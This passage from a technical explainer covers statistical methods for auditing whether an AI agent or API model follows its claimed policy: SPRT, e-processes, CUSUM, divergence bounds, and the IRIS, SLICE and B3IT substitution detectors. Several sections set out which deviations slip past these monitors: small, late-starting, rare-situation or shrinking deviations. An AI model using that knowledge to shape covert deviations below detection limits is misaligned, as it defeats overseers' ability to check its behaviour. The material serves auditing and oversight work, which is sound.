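With independent orders, the expected length follows from *Wald's identity*: the expected total at the end of the test equals the average step multiplied by the expected number of steps. If the agent deviates, the average step is 0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031, or about 0.0163 upwards. If it is honest, the average step is 0.02 × 0.916 − 0.98 × 0.031, or about 0.0121 downwards. (The sizes of these average steps are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which also limit how short any test with given error rates can be.)

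A test of a deviating agent ends near 6.86 with probability 0.95 and near −2.99 with probability 0.05, so the expected final total is about 6.36. Dividing by the average step of 0.0163 per order gives about 390 orders. For an honest agent, the test nearly always ends near −2.99, and dividing by the average step size of 0.0121 gives about 245 orders. The test takes fewer orders for an honest agent, even though the average step is smaller, because the auditor chose to require less evidence for clearing an agent than for accusing one, which puts the lower limit much closer to zero.

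These figures ignore overshoot. Since a purchase from X can carry the total at most 0.916 past the upper limit, the true average for a deviating agent is between about 390 and 445 orders. For an honest agent, it is between about 245 and 250.

| | Fixed test | SPRT |
|---|---|---|
| Orders if the agent is honest | 763 | about 245 on average |
| Orders if the agent chooses X 5% of the time | 763 | about 390 on average, somewhat more with overshoot |
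| Lowest likelihood ratio that leads to an accusation | about 43 | 950 |

In many cases, the SPRT needs at most half as many observations on average as a fixed test, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the SPRT to software testing of AI agents, where each trial costs money. In its example, the tester checks whether an agent still completes 90% of its tasks or has dropped to 80%, with an α of 0.05 and a β of 0.10. A fixed test takes about 109 trials, while the SPRT takes about 52 on average if the agent still completes 90%.

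Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test whose two error rates are both no higher than those of a given SPRT has a smaller expected number of observations, whichever hypothesis is true. *The sequential probability ratio test* calls this result "unexpectedly strong". It implies that an auditor who keeps the same error rates cannot catch deviating agents sooner on average than the SPRT does, even if she spends more time on honest ones.

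The theorem has restrictions that matter in an audit. It concerns average test length, so the test of a particular agent can run for well over 763 orders without reaching either limit, and an auditor with a deadline may prefer the fixed test. It also applies to the SPRT's actual error rates, which may differ from the ones the auditor chose. If overshoot lowers the false-accusation rate to, say, 0.06%, she gets more protection than she asked for, and a test that used the whole 0.1% could be shorter. Finally, the theorem applies only when the agent is following one of the two specified policies.

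### Deviations the test can miss

The auditor specified a rate of 5%, but the operator may have chosen another. If the rate were 8%, the test would usually end in an accusation after about 160 orders. But the test is likely to miss an agent whose rate is only slightly above its claim. Suppose the agent chooses X 3% of the time, which is 1.5 times the rate it claims. The running total rises on average only if the rate is above 3.3%, so it would drift down towards clearance. The auditor would accuse such an agent only between 11% and 14% of the time. Her β of 5% doesn't limit the chance of missing this agent, because it applies only to agents with a rate of 5%.

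Rates close to 3.3% also take the longest to test, because the total has little or no tendency to rise or fall. At exactly that rate, the expected length is between about 720 and 830 orders, so the SPRT loses its advantage over the fixed test. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics states that an SPRT can take longer on average than a fixed test when the true rate is between the two specified values.

Worse, the test can quickly clear an agent whose deviation would be obvious in a different test. If the operator has secretly dropped X altogether, the auditor clears the agent at order 97. If a timer sends exactly every 50th order to X, she clears it at order 188, after three purchases. Neither agent behaves more like the 5% policy than like the claimed one. Clearing an agent therefore means only that the log is about 20 times as likely under the claimed policy as under one particular rival. The auditor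 should name that rival when she reports the result.

If the rival is wrong, the test is weaker, but the bound on false accusations still holds. That bound depends on the claimed policy and on the auditor having fixed the rival in advance, not on whether the rival correctly describes how a dishonest agent would behave. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use the same running ratio to look for groups of inputs on which an AI system performs badly. They note that a fixed rival can be a poor choice for detecting a particular failure, and they try a version that re-estimates the rival from earlier results.

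The SPRT also assumes that the agent follows one of the two policies throughout. Suppose the operator is honest for 1,000 orders and then signs the commission deal. An auditor using the SPRT would probably have cleared the agent after about 245 orders and stopped checking. If she had removed the lower limit and continued, the honest orders would have brought her total down to about −12 by the time the deviation began. At 0.0163 per order, the total would then take about 1,170 orders to reach ln 1,000, compared with about 420 if she had started it at zero on the day of the deal.

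## What if the auditor does not know how or when the agent deviates?

The SPRT needs a rival policy fixed in advance, and it can miss an agent that deviates in some other way or only later. The auditor can calculate a p-value from the claimed policy alone, as the probability that an honest agent would have bought from supplier X at least as often as this one did. But if she recalculates it after each order and accuses the agent as soon as it falls to 5% or less, she will eventually accuse every honest agent.

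### Why repeated p-values accuse everybody

With a threshold of 5%, the auditor accuses an agent that buys from X at least once in its first two orders, twice in its first 18, or three times in its first 41. An honest agent therefore has a 4.0% chance of being accused by order 2, 7.8% by order 18 and 10.3% by order 41. Any single check would wrongly accuse at most 5% of honest agents, but the total grows because later checks accuse some honest agents that earlier checks did not.

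The risk of a false accusation also keeps growing. Suppose the auditor checks only at orders 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 and so on. At each check, 99% of the orders are new, so the result hardly depends on the previous one, and an honest agent faces a new risk of about 5% of being accused. Its chance of passing every check shrinks towards zero, and extra checks in between can only lower that chance. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) derives the same conclusion from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far random sums stray. A stricter threshold only delays the false accusation.

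Stopping at the first small p-value also inflates false positives in samples of ordinary size. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, simulated users of website experiments who stopped this way, and found more than twice the intended rate of false positives with 10,000 observations. Scientists do this too. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, quote a psychologist who tested about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way, and who said that at the time it "seemed like saving money".

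### Testing by betting

Ramdas and colleagues describe a different measure of evidence, which allows the auditor to look as often as she likes. She starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claimed policy:

1. Before each order, she chooses a bet, which specifies what she will receive for each choice the agent might make.
2. The bet has to be fair. If the claimed policy is true, the expected payoff for each unit she stakes is exactly one unit.
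3. She sees the order, collects the payoff and stakes all of it on the next bet. She can't borrow, so her wealth never falls below zero.

For example, a bet might pay 2.5 units if the agent chooses X and 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, if it doesn't. This is fair because 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × (0.95/0.98) = 1. The two payoffs are the likelihood ratios from the previous section, so the likelihood ratio of the log equals the wealth of an auditor who makes this bet on every order. Every fair bet also corresponds to some rival policy. A bet that pays 10 units on X and 0.82 otherwise suits an auditor who suspects that the agent chooses X 20% of the time.

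If the agent is honest, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against the claimed policy. *Ville's inequality* (1939) quantifies this evidence. If the agent is honest, the probability that the auditor's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose she stops betting once she has 1,000 units. Her bets are fair, so her expected wealth is still at most the one unit she started with. If she reached 1,000 units with a probability above 0.001, those cases alone would push her expected wealth above one unit. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the simpler example that the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

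The auditor can therefore accuse the agent when her wealth reaches 1,000, with a false-accusation rate of at most 0.1%, even if she checks after every order forever. She can also stop when her budget runs out and resume if she gets more money. Her wealth is an *e-process*, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 for an honest agent, no matter when the auditor stops.

The auditor has to report her current wealth, which can fall. If it peaked at 400 and is now 5, her e-process is 5, because she could not have known at 400 that it would go no higher. But Ramdas and colleagues note that 1 divided by the highest wealth so far, here 1/400, is a p-value that stays valid even if she checks continually.

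The freedom to stop at any time can reduce a test's power. An auditor who knows that she will stop by order 763 doesn't need protection against a false accusation at order 5,000. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that when the test has a fixed end, a threshold below 1/α can be enough to keep the probability of a false accusation at or below α. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes a method that also lets the auditor check after every observation up to a fixed end, but it works by predicting the decision that a fixed-sample test would reach there.

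### Betting without a known rival

An auditor who doesn't know the true rate would not be making a fair bet if she looked at the log and then used whichever rate fit it best. After one order, the best-fitting rate is 100% if the agent chose X, for a ratio of 50, and 0% if it didn't, for a ratio of 1/0.98. If the agent is honest, the expected ratio is 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × (1/0.98) = 2, so she would double her money on average.

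Instead, she can divide her money among several rivals before she starts. Each part grows or shrinks separately, and her wealth is their sum. This is still a fair bet, because an average of fair bets is fair. Suppose she puts a quarter of her money on 0.5%, in case the operator is avoiding X, and a quarter on each of 3%, 5% and 8%, in case it is favouring X. The table shows the likelihood ratio for each rival after 600 orders, and their average, which is her wealth.

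| Orders to X out of 600 | 0.5% | 3% | 5% | 8% | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,082 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 2,271 |
| 12 | under 0.01 | 0.31 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 18 | under 0.01 | 3.8 | 0.20 | under 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 30 | under 0.01 | 554 | 17,450 | 264 | 4,567 |

She accuses the agent in the first and last rows, although the SPRT would have cleared it in the first row at order 97. With the mixture, her wealth is always at least a quarter of what it would have been if she had bet everything on the best of the four rivals, so against an agent that chooses X 5% of the time she needs at most about 85 extra orders on average. Small deviations are still hard to detect, as the third row shows. If the agent chooses X 3% of the time, her wealth will typically take about 3,700 orders to reach 1,000.

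Ville and Wald both used mixtures, and the statistician Herbert Robbins developed them from the late 1960s into *tests of power one*. These tests spread the money over a continuous range of rivals and never clear an agent, so they eventually detect any constant deviation within the range, however small. The length of the test depends only weakly on how the money is spread. In simulations by Johari and colleagues, a tenfold error in the variance of the mixture lengthened the average test by less than 5%, and a thousandfold error doubled it.

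Spreading the money evenly over all rates from 0% to 100% would waste most of it here on rates such as 40% or 90%, which nobody suspects. After 30 purchases from X in 600 orders, an auditor who did this would have only about 390 units, too little for an accusation.

The auditor can also *learn the rival*. Before each order, she estimates X's share from the earlier orders and bets as if that were the true rate. The bet stays fair however she makes the estimate, as long as she doesn't use the order she is betting on. But if she uses the raw share and the agent hasn't chosen X yet, her estimate is 0%, and the first purchase from X wipes out her wealth for good. She can avoid this by adding two imaginary purchases to the record, one from X and one from another supplier. For a choice between two options, this gives exactly the same wealth as the even spread over all rates, so it has the same weakness.

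### When the claim allows many policies

So far, the operator has claimed one exact probability for X. Suppose the operator claims only that X's share is the same for large and small orders, without saying what that share is. Many policies would then fit the claim, and a bet that is fair under one may be profitable under another.

In 2020, Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan proposed a solution called *universal inference*. The auditor divides the probability of the log under her rival, which may be a mixture or a learned one, by the highest probability that *any* honest policy gives to the log. In the example, her rival would have separate rates for large and small orders, learned from earlier orders, while the denominator would use the single rate that best fits the whole log so far. If the agent is honest, its true policy can't give the log a higher probability than the best-fitting honest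 policy does. Her ratio is therefore never more than her wealth would have been in a fair bet against the true policy, and Ville's inequality still applies. The test is weaker than that bet because the honest rate is fitted to the log after the fact, while her rival's rates are learned only from earlier orders.

If the auditor can only draw samples, she can bet on comparisons between them. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), the auditor sends each prompt to a baseline model and to the model under test, and a program scores both answers for the behaviour of interest. A neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, then converts the two scores into a bet. The auditor rejects the hypothesis that the models behave alike when her wealth reaches 1/α. (The test can also tolerate small differences.)

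The guarantee is weaker if the auditor has to estimate the honest agent's probabilities, because an error may turn a fair bet into a profitable one. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2026) addresses this problem in monitoring agents step by step for signs that a task will fail. The method learns a likelihood ratio from past runs, then records the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs. It uses these maximums, rather than 1/α, to set a threshold that few successful runs would cross. Keeping false alarms rare takes a lot of data. By the paper's formula, an auditor who wants to be 95% sure that her false-accusation rate is at most 0.1% needs at least 2,995 logs from honest agents.

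### Comparing an agent with simulated copies

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy test whether an agent follows a hypothesised policy without naming any rival. Their method compares the agent's record with records that the policy might have produced:

1. At each step, the tester notes the agent's action and draws one action from the hypothesised policy in the same situation. Over time, this gives a real record and a simulated one.
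2. She scores both records and averages the difference between their scores over all the steps so far.
3. She draws further simulated records, usually 50, and compares each with the first simulated record in the same way. This shows how large the difference tends to be when the hypothesis is true.
4. She fits a *skew-normal* curve, a bell curve that may lean to one side, to these simulated differences and uses it to turn the real difference into a p-value.

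The paper tests three scores. The first divides the probability of each action by that of the most likely action, then averages the results. If the claimed policy gives 40% of orders to its most likely supplier and 2% to X, an order to X scores 0.02/0.40 = 0.05 and an order to the most likely supplier scores 1. The second score measures how close each action's probability is to that of a typical action under the policy. The third compares how often the agent took each action overall with the frequency expected under the policy.

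The simulations covered 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, with agents that had 2, 10 or 20 possible actions. The hypothesis was correct in half of the interactions. The agents' action probabilities changed randomly from step to step, and the tester rejected the hypothesis when the p-value was below 0.01. Accuracy was often close to 100%, and using 100 simulated records instead of 50 made little difference. The third score failed when used alone, because all these agents took each action about equally often in the long run. Adding either of the other scores fixed this, although the second and third together needed much more evidence when there were many actions.

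In tests on 78 simple games, the method was less accurate on wrong hypotheses about agents that react to other players. Some of these agents differed from the hypothesis only in situations that the other player never brought about. Accuracy improved, especially for agents built as decision trees, when the other player acted at random and so brought about more situations. An auditor who only reads old logs has the same problem if the agent favours X only on orders of an unusual size.

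These p-values are not safe for making accusations under continual checking. The method calculates a new one after every action without correcting for the number of looks, so the argument about widely spaced checks applies here too. The reported accuracy doesn't show how many honest agents the test ever rejected, which an operator facing a lasting accusation needs to know. It is the average share of *time steps* with a correct decision, so an accuracy of 99% for correct hypotheses could mean that the test rejected 1% of honest agents throughout, or that it rejected every honest agent for 100 of the 10,000 steps.

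The way the method calculates its p-value also makes it more cautious. It divides the height of the fitted curve at the observed difference by the height of the curve's peak, instead of using a tail probability. If the curve is an ordinary bell curve, a value of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about three standard deviations, which has a true two-sided p-value of about 0.0024. This lowers the risk of a false alarm at each look, but the risk still accumulates over repeated looks. The paper recommends combining p-values with other evidence. The test suits an auditor looking for grounds for suspicion, and she could also use it for an accusation if she committed in advance to reading the p-value only once.

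### When the auditor chooses what to test

Auditors who can send an agent test cases usually choose each case based on earlier results. Betting allows this, as long as the auditor chooses the case and the bet before she sees the outcome. Zhou and colleagues choose cases this way to test two hypotheses at once. The first is that the AI system has no weak spot, meaning no group of inputs above a certain size on which its accuracy is below a target. The second is that the auditor's search will settle on a weak spot within a certain number of cases. The system fails the audit if she rejects the first hypothesis and passes if she rejects the second.

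The second hypothesis takes time to reject, because a search that has found nothing so far might still succeed later. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can pass a sound system more often than the test's permitted error rate before the search budget runs out. They also prove that a pass only shows that the system is sound if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak spot that exists.

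In their main experiment, they took 448 difficult science questions and simulated systems with different accuracies on them. The target accuracy was 85%, and the worst system answered 25% to 40% of chemistry questions correctly. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, with an α of 5%, and they ran each set-up 100 times. An auditor who knew where the weak spot was needed 15 to 25 questions to find enough evidence. Among the auditors who had to search, the most powerful method combined a learned rival with bets that started at different times, because finding the weak spot takes a while. No auditor reported a weak spot in a system that had none, but those who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed faulty systems.

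A similar pattern appeared with a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The searching auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

An auditor of a purchasing agent could search in the same way for the kinds of order on which the agent favours X. An honest agent keeps its protection against false accusation no matter how cleverly she searches. But how strongly a pass suggests that the agent follows its policy depends on how good her search was.

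### Deviations that start late

Starting bets at different times also helps catch the operator who signs a commission deal after 1,000 honest orders. The SPRT without a lower limit would take about 1,170 more orders to do so. Suppose the auditor divides her money into 100 equal stakes and begins betting with a new one every 100 orders. The eleventh stake starts just as the deal begins. It has to grow 100,000-fold to bring her total wealth to 1,000, which takes about 710 orders on average. Her false-accusation rate over the whole period is still at most 0.1%. However, she has no new stakes left after 10,000 orders.

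For monitoring without an end date, the usual choice is the *cumulative sum* or *CUSUM* rule, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total like that of the SPRT, but resets it to zero whenever it would become negative:

new total = max(0, old total + log likelihood ratio of the latest order).

The auditor raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit *h*. Because of the resets, a long honest period can't offset evidence of a later deviation.

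The CUSUM rule eventually raises an alarm against every honest agent, so the auditor controls the *average time to a false alarm* instead of the probability of ever having one, which Ville's inequality bounds. Resetting the total amounts to starting a new bet at every order and following the most successful one. If the agent is honest, each bet has a probability of at most e^−*h* of ever reaching the limit, so the average time to a false alarm is at least e^*h* orders. For one false alarm per million orders, a limit of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, is enough. The total needs at least 16 purchases from X to reach this limit.

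The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 how quickly such a rule can respond. If the average time to a false alarm has to be at least γ orders, and γ is large, then the shortest possible average delay after the change is approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / *D*,

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average step of the total once the agent deviates. The delay here is for the worst moment at which the change could happen, and CUSUM achieves it. In the running example, *D* is 0.0163, so the auditor needs about 13.8/0.0163 ≈ 850 orders after the change to flag the agent. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, allowing a false alarm every 100,000 orders instead of every million would save only about 140 orders.

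The limit of 13.8 is conservative because bets that start a few orders apart share nearly all their evidence. A more precise calculation for this example gives more than 100 million orders between false alarms. An auditor willing to accept one false alarm per million orders could lower the limit to about 9 and flag the agent after roughly 520 orders.

In *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), Mridul, Khan and colleagues use a similar running total to detect when an opponent in a game switches strategy. Each action adds an error of 1 minus its probability under the assumed policy. Part of the total decays at each step, and an alarm is triggered when the total passes a threshold. To set the decay, they assume that an opponent who has switched chooses every action equally often. This works poorly for subtle steering. With two options, X and everyone else, the average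 error is 0.039 for an honest agent, 0.068 for one that chooses X 5% of the time, and 0.5 for one that chooses both options equally often.

Every honest agent eventually sets off a CUSUM alarm, so an alarm justifies suspicion but not an accusation. The auditor can follow it with a new test that starts with one unit of wealth and uses only orders after the alarm. If the agent still chooses X 5% of the time, the test's wealth will take about 420 more orders on average to reach 1,000 units.

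## How many actions does it take to detect a deviation?

The average step of 0.0163 per order determines how long the SPRT takes and how soon a CUSUM alarm follows a change. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between an agent that chooses supplier X 5% of the time and one that chooses it 2% of the time. It also limits how quickly any other test can detect the deviation.

### KL divergence

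In general, the KL divergence is the average log likelihood ratio that one action yields when the rival policy is the true one. For a claimed policy *P* and a rival *R*, it is the sum over all actions

*D* = Σ *R*(action) × ln(*R*(action)/*P*(action)).

The divergence is zero only if the two policies give every action the same probability. It is infinite if the rival policy allows an action that the claimed policy rules out. Swapping the two policies gives a different number. Here it is 0.0121, which is how much an honest agent's total falls per order.

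Jacobsen, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that no betting strategy can make the expected logarithm of such a measure of evidence grow faster than *D* per observation, and that the likelihood ratio achieves this rate. When *D* is 0.0163 per order, the evidence against a deviating agent typically grows by 1.6% with each order.

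### A bound that no test can beat

Suppose a test accuses a deviating agent with probability 1 − β and an honest one with probability α. If orders are independent, the minimum average length of the test follows in three steps:

1. If the agent deviates, the log likelihood ratio rises by *D* per order on average. By Wald's identity, its expected value at the end is the expected number of orders times *D*.
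2. Now suppose that someone hears only the verdict. An accusation has a likelihood ratio of (1 − β)/α, and any other outcome has a ratio of β/(1 − α). For a deviating agent, the average logarithm of these ratios is (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α)). This is the *binary divergence* between 1 − β and α.
3. The verdict can't contain more evidence than the log it came from. Its ratio is a kind of average (a harmonic mean) of the ratios of all the logs that lead to it, and the logarithm of that average is never higher than the average of the logarithms.

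Therefore

expected number of orders × *D* ≥ binary divergence between 1 − β and α.

*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) derives its bound in the same way. With an α of 0.001 and a β of 0.05, the binary divergence is 0.95 × 6.86 − 0.05 × 2.99 ≈ 6.36, so catching a 5% agent takes at least 6.36/0.0163 ≈ 390 orders on average. The SPRT gave the same figure, apart from overshoot. It needs almost no extra orders because all the logs that result in an accusation have nearly the same ratio. The fixed test of 763 orders, by contrast, treats a log with a ratio of 43 the same as one with a ratio in the millions.

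The table shows the bound for other rates. The second column is the fraction of orders the operator would have to send straight to X. The last column comes from the same argument with the two policies swapped.

| Actual share of X | Fraction sent straight to X | Divergence per order | Minimum average orders if the agent deviates | Minimum average orders if it is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.0006 | 10,800 | 5,400 |
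| 3% | 1.0% | 0.0022 | 2,900 | 1,500 |
| 5% | 3.1% | 0.0163 | 390 | 245 |
| 10% | 8.2% | 0.0843 | 75 | 58 |

The minimum number of orders needed to detect a deviation depends far more on the size of the deviation than on the strictness of the test. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only about doubles the minimum for an agent whose true rate is 5%, from 390 to 790 orders. If the true rate is 3%, the minimum is more than seven times as high.

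These figures assume that the auditor knows which rate to test for. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) studies tests of power one, which must eventually catch every deviation. With β at zero, the binary divergence becomes ln(1/α), so the minimum for a 5% agent is about 420 orders. The paper proves that for deviations close to the claimed policy, the average length generally has to grow at least as fast as (1/*D*) × ln ln(1/*D*). The double logarithm is the extra factor needed when the size of the deviation is unknown, and it rises only from 1.9 to 2.6 as *D* falls from one in a thousand to one in a million.

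Detecting a deviation from a vaguer claim takes more actions. Agrawal and colleagues show that if many policies fit the claim, the agent's divergence from the closest of them sets the bound. If the operator had claimed only that X's share is at most 3%, an agent that gives X a 5% share would have a divergence of 0.0057, and the minimum would rise from 390 orders to about 1,100.

### When the number of orders is fixed

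Suppose an auditor has a fixed number of orders, *n*, and holds β constant. By *Stein's lemma*, the lowest α she can achieve shrinks, to a first approximation, like e^(−*nD*) as *n* grows, whatever constant level of β she chooses. For a 5% agent, each tenfold reduction in α eventually requires about 140 more orders.

The formula is accurate only when *n* is very large. For an α of 0.001, it gives about 420 orders, but the best fixed test needs 763. The number of purchases in a deviating agent's log varies by chance, so an auditor who wants to miss only 5% of deviating agents has to allow for logs that happen to show weaker evidence of deviation. This allowance grows with the square root of *n*, so it becomes small relative to *n* only in very long logs.

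If the auditor wants *both* errors to shrink together, the relevant quantity is the *Chernoff information*. For a claimed policy *P* and a rival *R*, it is

*C* = −min ln Σ *P*(action)^(1−λ) × *R*(action)^λ,

where the sum is over all actions and the minimum is over values of λ between 0 and 1. The sum of the two error rates then shrinks roughly like e^(−*nC*). For rates of 2% and 5%, *C* is only 0.0035, so a tenfold reduction in both errors costs about 650 orders.

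A sequential test avoids this compromise because it can stop at different times for honest and deviating agents. Its average length depends instead on the two KL divergences. When both error rates are extremely small, a fixed test therefore needs about 3.5 to 4.6 times as many orders as the SPRT needs on average.

### Agents that deviate only occasionally

Suppose the agent follows its claimed policy most of the time and a different policy in a fraction ε of cases. Detecting the deviation takes more actions as ε falls. How quickly that number grows depends on whether the claimed policy could plausibly have produced the deviating actions.

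The *squared Hellinger distance* helps to explain this. To calculate it, the auditor takes the square root of each action's probability under both policies, squares the difference, and adds up the results. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), the number of observations needed to bring the sum of the two error rates below 1/10 is proportional to 1 divided by this distance, up to a constant factor. (*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends the result to cases where the two permitted error rates differ.)

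If the claimed policy already takes an action with probability *p*, raising this probability by a small amount δ adds about δ²/(4*p*) to the distance. The number of observations needed therefore grows as 1/δ², so halving δ quadruples it. If the claimed policy never takes the action, raising its probability from zero to δ adds (√δ)² = δ to the distance. The number needed then grows as 1/δ, so halving δ only doubles it.

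An honest agent also buys from supplier X, so an order from X is possible under either policy. Halving the fraction of diverted orders from 3.1% to 1.5% raises the minimum number of orders needed to detect the deviation from 390 to about 1,350. Halving the fraction from 1.0% to 0.5% raises the minimum nearly fourfold.

Suppose every diverted order also came with a kind of delivery note that the claimed policy writes only once in 100,000 orders. If 3.1% of orders were diverted, the first such note would appear after 33 orders on average. Its likelihood ratio would be about 3,000, which is enough for an accusation. If 1.5% were diverted, the average wait would only double, to 65 orders. An auditor who records only the supplier's name would miss this evidence.

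The square law also means that some deviations never become reliably detectable. If a deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the log gets longer, the extra orders only make up for the weaker evidence in each one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proves that the power of even the best test then approaches a fixed level below 1. A constant deviation is always detectable in a long enough log. An auditor who finds nothing should therefore state the smallest deviation she could have detected in a log of that length.

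### Detecting a substituted model

These scaling laws matter in practice for gateways, which sell access to many companies' language models through one interface and may quietly substitute cheaper ones. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present an audit called IRIS that needs only the returned text:

1. The auditor repeatedly asks the claimed model and a list of possible substitutes for something random, such as eight random digits. Language models are bad at this, each in its own way.
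2. She trains a classifier to score how unusual a reply would be for the claimed model. A reply that scores above a threshold counts as a *tell*.
3. From how often each model produces tells, she calculates how many queries she needs for her chosen error rates. She fixes this number before contacting the suspect.
4. She sends the suspect that many queries and flags it if there are too many tells. The share of tells also gives an estimate of ε, the fraction of requests that went to the substitute.

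If the substitute produces a tell with probability *q*, then ln(1/β)/(ε*q*) queries are enough to see at least one tell with probability 1 − β. This number grows only as 1/ε, but a single tell justifies flagging the suspect only if the claimed model almost never produces one. For an audit of *m* queries, its probability of a tell has to be at most α/*m* per reply. Verifying this takes many more queries to the claimed model than the audit makes to the suspect. For an audit of 50 queries, it takes about 3,000 replies with an α of 5% and about 150,000 with an α of 0.1%.

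Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 models, mixing real replies from two models at a time to imitate a cheating gateway. They counted the queries needed for a batch of mixed replies to look more suspicious than an honest batch 95% of the time. For the median pair of models, this took about 64 queries when 5% of replies came from the substitute, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%, which fits the 1/ε law. These figures show how the difficulty scales, but not how many queries an accusation needs, because they do not correspond to any particular false-accusation rate.

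The version meant for practical use sends 80 queries and compares the share of tells with a rate measured on honest replies. Its average power was 0.85 when 30% of replies came from the substitute, 0.67 at 20%, 0.30 at 10% and 0.11 at 5%. The average false-alarm rate was 1.7%, but for one pair of models the test flagged 56% of honest batches. A more careful calculation reduced this worst case to 39%, but it also lowered average power at 30% substitution from 0.85 to 0.78.

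The reported power also covers only 218 of the 272 possible pairs. IRIS left the other 54 undecided because the substitute produced too few extra tells. Some of these pairs were close relatives, such as two models from the GPT-4 series. In others, the claimed model's replies were not distinctive enough for another model's to stand out. In a separate test, IRIS could not reliably distinguish a model at temperature 1.0 from the same model at 0.9 within 256 queries, even when every reply came from the changed version. Zhang and colleagues leave temperature out of the audit's scope because changing it earns the gateway nothing, but changing it is still a deviation if the operator promised a particular setting.

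Choosing the number of queries in advance did not always work either. With a target power of 0.9 at 30% dilution, average power was 0.73, and only 18% of the pairs that IRIS classed as testable reached the target. IRIS attributes the shortfall to small calibration samples of about 33 replies per pair.

IRIS reduces each reply to a yes or no. *SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) keeps more of the information and lets the auditor check after every reply. For each candidate value of ε, it compares a score for the new reply with scores for fresh replies simulated at that value, then multiplies the results into a running bet. The bet is fair even with a poor score, but a score close to the true likelihood ratio makes the evidence grow faster, up to the limit set by the KL divergence.

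One test of the method used two Qwen3 models whose replies hardly overlap. Asked for eight random digits, the claimed model answered 73951842 in 29% of cases, while the substitute answered 0123456789, which has ten digits, in 95%. With an α of 0.1, the median number of queries needed to rule out honest service was 30 when 5% of replies came from the substitute, 15 at 10%, 8 at 20%, 5 at 30% and 3 at 50%. At each rate, that many queries would include about 1.5 substituted replies on average.

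A betting version of IRIS took 73 queries at 10%, compared with 16 for SLICE in the same experiment. The original IRIS interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. When Cortinovis and colleagues checked it after every reply, it excluded the true value of ε at some point in up to 70% of runs.

An accusation would need a much smaller α than 0.1, and so more queries. This experiment compared each reply with ten simulated ones, so a reply could multiply the evidence by at most 11. Reaching a ratio of 1,000 would take at least three replies, even if the substitute answered every query. SLICE also has little power if the gateway uses a third model that the auditor didn't include.

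### Choosing where to look

Divergence yields evidence only in situations that the agent actually meets. For an agent whose policy depends on the situation, the expected evidence is the sum, over all situations, of

expected number of visits × divergence in that situation.

Suppose the agent chooses X for half of all rush orders and follows its claimed policy otherwise. The divergence on a rush order is 1.27, so detecting the deviation takes at least five rush orders on average. If one order in 100 is a rush order, that is about 500 orders in total. An auditor who counted purchases from X across all orders together would see a rate of 2.48% and need at least 11,600 orders. If the log contains no rush orders, no test can detect the deviation.

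If the auditor can choose the inputs, she should choose ones on which the policies are likely to differ most. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues do this with B3IT, a method for detecting changes in a model behind a paid service. It uses *border inputs*, on which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for most probable. At a temperature near zero, most inputs produce the same token every time, even after a slight change to the model. On a border input, the same change can break the tie, so that a token that used to appear about half the time disappears.

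To find border inputs, the auditor sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This worked for 73% to 78% of 131 commercial services, depending on how many prompts she tried and how much she would spend. B3IT then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. At each later check, it compares them with three new answers per input.

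In tests on altered open models, B3IT ranked a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest competing method that also used only text reached 88% at $67 a year. The researchers then monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes came from redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

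Even cheaper checks are possible if the service reports the log probabilities of its most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and compares the average log probabilities in two periods. The auditor reads the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from sampled actions, so the only noise is small variation from the provider's hardware and software. The test could detect a single step of additional training, and running it hourly cost $0.14 a year, about a thousandth of the cost of an earlier text-based test.

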